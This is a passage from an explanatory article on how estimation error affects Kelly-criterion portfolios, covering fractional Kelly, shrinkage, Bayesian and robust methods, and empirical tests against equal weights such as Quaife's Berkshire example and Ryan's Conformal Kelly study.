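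For this reason, errors in the means usually matter more than errors in the covariances. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, compared the two using simulated returns for 25 shares drawn at random from the S&P 500. One portfolio used improved estimates of the means with estimated covariances, and the other used plain averages with the true covariances. Over 1,000 trials, the first portfolio lost far less growth.

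### Sixty-three months of Berkshire Hathaway

Art Quaife's 1997 calculation for a company shows how misleading a short record can be. Without a limit on borrowing, the Kelly portfolio held about 20 times the company's wealth in Berkshire Hathaway, BioTime and an S&P 500 fund. Quaife had only 63 months of returns because BioTime's history was short. With that much data, the standard error of the average yearly return is about 34 percentage points for BioTime, 9 for Berkshire and 4 for the fund.

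Sampling error alone would not have justified a large cut from the full Kelly amount. The portfolio's calculated Sharpe ratio was about 2, so the formula for the best fraction of the full Kelly amount gives 86%, which still puts 17 times the company's wealth into shares. But the formula assumes that past returns are representative of future returns, and Thorp notes that these months fell within "the greatest bull market in history". The fund's Sharpe ratio was about 1.5, more than two and a half standard errors above the 0.33 given by Thorp's rough long-run figures for the index.

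Quaife therefore repeated the calculation with lower mean returns of 15% a year for Berkshire and BioTime and 12.5% for the fund. He set the volatilities at 20% for Berkshire, 100% for BioTime and 20.4% for the fund, taking the fund's figures from 1926 to 1995, and kept the correlations from the 63 months. The table compares the answers when the company could borrow up to 100% of its wealth.

| | Inputs from the 63 months | Conservative inputs |
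|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| BioTime | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0 | 0.18 |
| Calculated growth rate | 62% | 19% |
| Standard deviation | 45% | 30% |

The holdings changed much less than the calculated growth, partly because the borrowing limit kept their total at twice the company's wealth. Without a limit, the continuous-time formula would give total holdings of roughly four to five times wealth with the conservative inputs, compared with 20 times before. The large holding in Berkshire depends on Quaife's assumption that it would keep earning more than the index, with similar volatility. He and Thorp were convinced that Berkshire was the better investment, but five years of prices were too few to establish this.

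The company's board did not at first act on a recommendation to adopt the portfolio in the first column. It later sold some BioTime and bought more Berkshire. By March 1998 the company's portfolio had gained 73.5%, compared with 118% for the recommended one. Both shares rose sharply in those months, so the result is a poor test of the estimates.

### What the remedies assume

Fractional Kelly requires the fewest decisions because the investor chooses one number and multiplies every position by it. It works well if the calculated mix is roughly right and only the size is doubtful. Because it keeps the mix the same, halving a portfolio with weights of 13.6 and −11.4 still leaves dangerous positions of 6.8 and −5.7.

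An investor who also dislikes risk should reduce the bet twice, once for estimation error and once for risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is δ, the best share of the calculated portfolio to hold is S²/(S² + k/T) divided by δ. In the example with ten assets and 20 years, someone who would hold half Kelly with perfect knowledge should hold about 0.28 of the calculated portfolio. *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* proves that no single utility function makes fractional Kelly exactly optimal for every bet, but constant relative risk aversion comes close when the edge is small.

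#### Shrinkage

Shrinkage means moving an uncertain estimate towards a more stable target. Rising and Wyner show that shrinking every mean towards the risk-free rate is the same as fractional Kelly. If an investor cuts each estimated excess return to 60% of its value, the Kelly formula gives 60% of each full Kelly position. They conclude that fractional Kelly does well in practice mainly because it reduces estimation error.

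One shrinkage method minimises the squared error in the means. For one asset, this keeps the same share of the calculated portfolio as minimising the expected loss of growth, but for correlated assets the shares can differ. For two assets with a correlation of 0.99 and ten years of data, the method keeps 62% of the calculated portfolio, while minimising the expected loss of growth keeps 45%. Errors in the difference between the two means look small in percentage points but lead to very large positions.

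Shrinking the estimated means towards each other is better when the assets are similar. If the investor moves the estimates of 9% and 8% halfway towards their average, to 8.75% and 8.25%, growth is 6.4% a year, compared with 4.7% at half Kelly and 8.0% with the true means. The average is an ideal target in this example because the true means are equal. If the first asset did earn more, shrinking the estimates this way would discard some of its advantage.

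*Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios* (Han, Yu and Mathew, 2019) offers two corrections to the calculated weights, one that removes their bias and one that minimises the expected loss of growth. Hakobyan and Lototsky point out that both lead to fractional Kelly. An investor can also shrink the weights directly. *Optimal shrinkage-based portfolio selection in high dimensions* (2016) mixes the calculated portfolio with a target portfolio chosen by the investor, and estimates the best mixture from the data, even when there are more assets than observations.

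Banning short sales can have a similar effect. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that, for the portfolio with the lowest variance, such a ban is equivalent to shrinking some of the estimated covariances. Other investors avoid estimating expected returns because errors in those estimates do far more damage than errors in covariances, according to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026). They use only the covariances to choose the lowest-variance portfolio, and so give up trying to identify assets with higher returns.

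#### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian investor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true means, and updates it as returns arrive. Growth is linear in the means, so a log investor in the continuous-time model can put the updated expected values of the means into the Kelly formula.

Suppose the prior centres every excess return on zero, with covariance matrix τ²C. The updated means are then the past averages multiplied by

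T/(T + 1/τ²).

The prior is therefore equivalent to 1/τ² extra years of data in which the assets earned no more than cash. If the investor expects ten assets to have a combined squared Sharpe ratio of 0.64, τ² is 0.064 and the prior is equivalent to 15.6 years of such data. After 20 years of returns, the investor holds 20/35.6 = 0.56 of the calculated portfolio, the same share as before. After 40 years, the share rises to 0.72.

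This gives the investor a reason to start small and increase positions as evidence accumulates. But the answer depends on the prior, and the method assumes the true means stay constant. If they drift, old returns become less relevant and the share should not keep rising.

#### Robust methods

A robust investor chooses the portfolio that does best under the worst distribution in some set. *Robust Growth-Optimal Portfolios*, by Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann, uses the set of all distributions with given means and covariances and with returns uncorrelated over time. The investor chooses a horizon and an acceptable chance of failure, such as 5%. The method then finds the fixed weights that maximize the growth the investor can guarantee with 95% probability under every distribution in the set, using a quadratic approximation of growth. The guaranteed growth may be negative over short horizons.

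"Robust Growth-Optimal Portfolios" uses a finite horizon because the ordinary Kelly guarantee can take a very long time to matter. It cites a calculation in which being 95% sure that Kelly wins takes 208 years against cash and 4,700 years against an all-stock portfolio. The paper's portfolios behave approximately like fractional Kelly, with the fraction determined by the horizon and the chance of failure. The basic version takes the means as given, so it protects against an unexpected shape of the distribution but not against wrong means. An extension lets the means and covariances vary.

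The Wasserstein-Kelly portfolio also allows for errors in the estimated means, since it guards against every distribution within a set distance of the past returns. Jonathan Li tested distances of 10% to 40% of the assets' average log return. Larger distances made the results vary less between random selections of shares, as we would expect from portfolios closer to equal weights.

Lillo and colleagues use options to protect against misjudging the size of price moves. In one example, a stock is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by a third, and a bond earns 5%. The Kelly portfolio puts 0.20 of wealth in the stock. An investor who thinks the stock will either triple or lose two-thirds puts in 0.46 instead, and the log growth rate of wealth is 4.7% a period, slightly less than the bond's 4.9%. They show that a suitable mix of Kelly portfolios with and without options is robust to such errors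 in the long run. The proof applies to a market with two possible price moves, where the option's price contains the same mistake as the investor's estimate.

Another approach is to average many estimated portfolios. In *The Kelly Growth Optimal Portfolio with Ensemble Learning*, Shen et al. calculate Kelly portfolios from resampled data and random subsets of the assets and then combine them. Averaging reduces weights that depend on a few returns, but it can't correct for a return history that is unrepresentative as a whole.

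### Tests against equal weights

An investor who puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets makes no estimates. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 models of portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models was consistently better. The paper's 2006 draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios. The weights in the third column are based on the previous ten years.

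| Assets | Best mix in hindsight | Mix estimated from past returns | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The first column overstates what an investor with perfect knowledge could have expected, because the best mix in hindsight also benefits from chance. The other two columns can be compared fairly, and equal weights did better in all three cases.

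Although the models use means and variances, the test is relevant to Kelly investors because one of its measures, the mean excess return minus half the variance, is approximately growth above cash. In the draft, only two results were significantly better than equal weights on this measure. Both came from the same set of assets, with short sales banned, and earned 0.90% and 0.88% a month, against 0.73% for equal weights. With dozens of comparisons, two such results could easily be chance. The models did better with only three assets, where there was less to estimate. Unlike Kelly allocation, the main tests kept all the money in risky assets, but including cash led to similar conclusions.

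DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data an investor would need for the estimated portfolio to beat equal weights. For 25 assets the answer was about 3,000 months, and for 50 it was more than 6,000. The k/(2T) result explains why. If the best mix has a Sharpe ratio of S and equal weights have a ratio of E, the estimated portfolio has higher expected growth only when

T > k/(S² − E²).

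With 25 assets and ratios of 0.50 and 0.39, that takes about 255 years. Holding the best share of the estimated portfolio reduces this to about 155 years. Fractional Kelly therefore helps, but not nearly enough for someone with ten years of data. In their simulations, too, methods designed to deal with estimation error reduced the required record only moderately. In the tests on real returns, Bayesian shrinkage of the means did only slightly better than plain averages.

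*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* points out that equal weights can beat an estimated portfolio and still be far from the true best one, so these results don't show that equal weights are close to optimal. Equal weights are hard to beat when the assets are numerous and alike, but they would be a poor way to divide money between a bond fund and a single biotechnology share. Optimisation has also done better in some markets. Among Chinese shares, for example, optimised portfolios without short sales kept an advantage over equal weights after trading costs.

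### More recent tests

Corrected Kelly portfolios have done better than uncorrected ones in several tests. Han et al. report that their two corrections improved long-term results in the US stock market, and Shen et al. found that averaged portfolios outperformed ten other strategies on four datasets. But the inventors of a method usually choose how to test it after seeing some of the data, so their results are likely to be favourable.

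Ryan (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Conformal Kelly* by fixing the strategies, comparisons and criteria before looking at the test data. The strategies traded eight exchange-traded funds holding shares or commodities. They estimated each fund's mean return from past returns and its volatility from the size of past forecast errors, ignored covariances, and bet 15% of the resulting Kelly amount. A separate limit capped total positions at twice the investor's wealth.

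| | 2016–2021, used to design the strategies | January 2022 – September 2024, kept sealed |
|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Second strategy, with a control on losses | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| Equal weights without borrowing | – | 9.5% |

These are yearly growth rates after trading costs but before borrowing costs, which would have made the strategies look worse when cash was paying 4% to 5%. Both strategies also had lower Sharpe ratios than each of the nine portfolios Ryan chose for comparison.

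We would expect part of the large drop from the first period to the second because an AI agent had tried about 200 versions on the same six years. The best of 200 unrelated, worthless strategies would show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 over six years by luck. The effect is smaller here because the versions were closely related, and market conditions also changed in 2022.

The shortfall against equal weights is much weaker evidence. If the difference between two portfolios' returns has a yearly volatility of 10%, their growth rates would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the gap to reach two standard errors over 2.7 years. The test also provides little evidence about whether 15% was the right fraction. Before the limit, the first strategy's positions averaged over four times wealth in the design period, and the limit applied on 98% of days, so changing the fraction would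 have made little difference to what the investor held.
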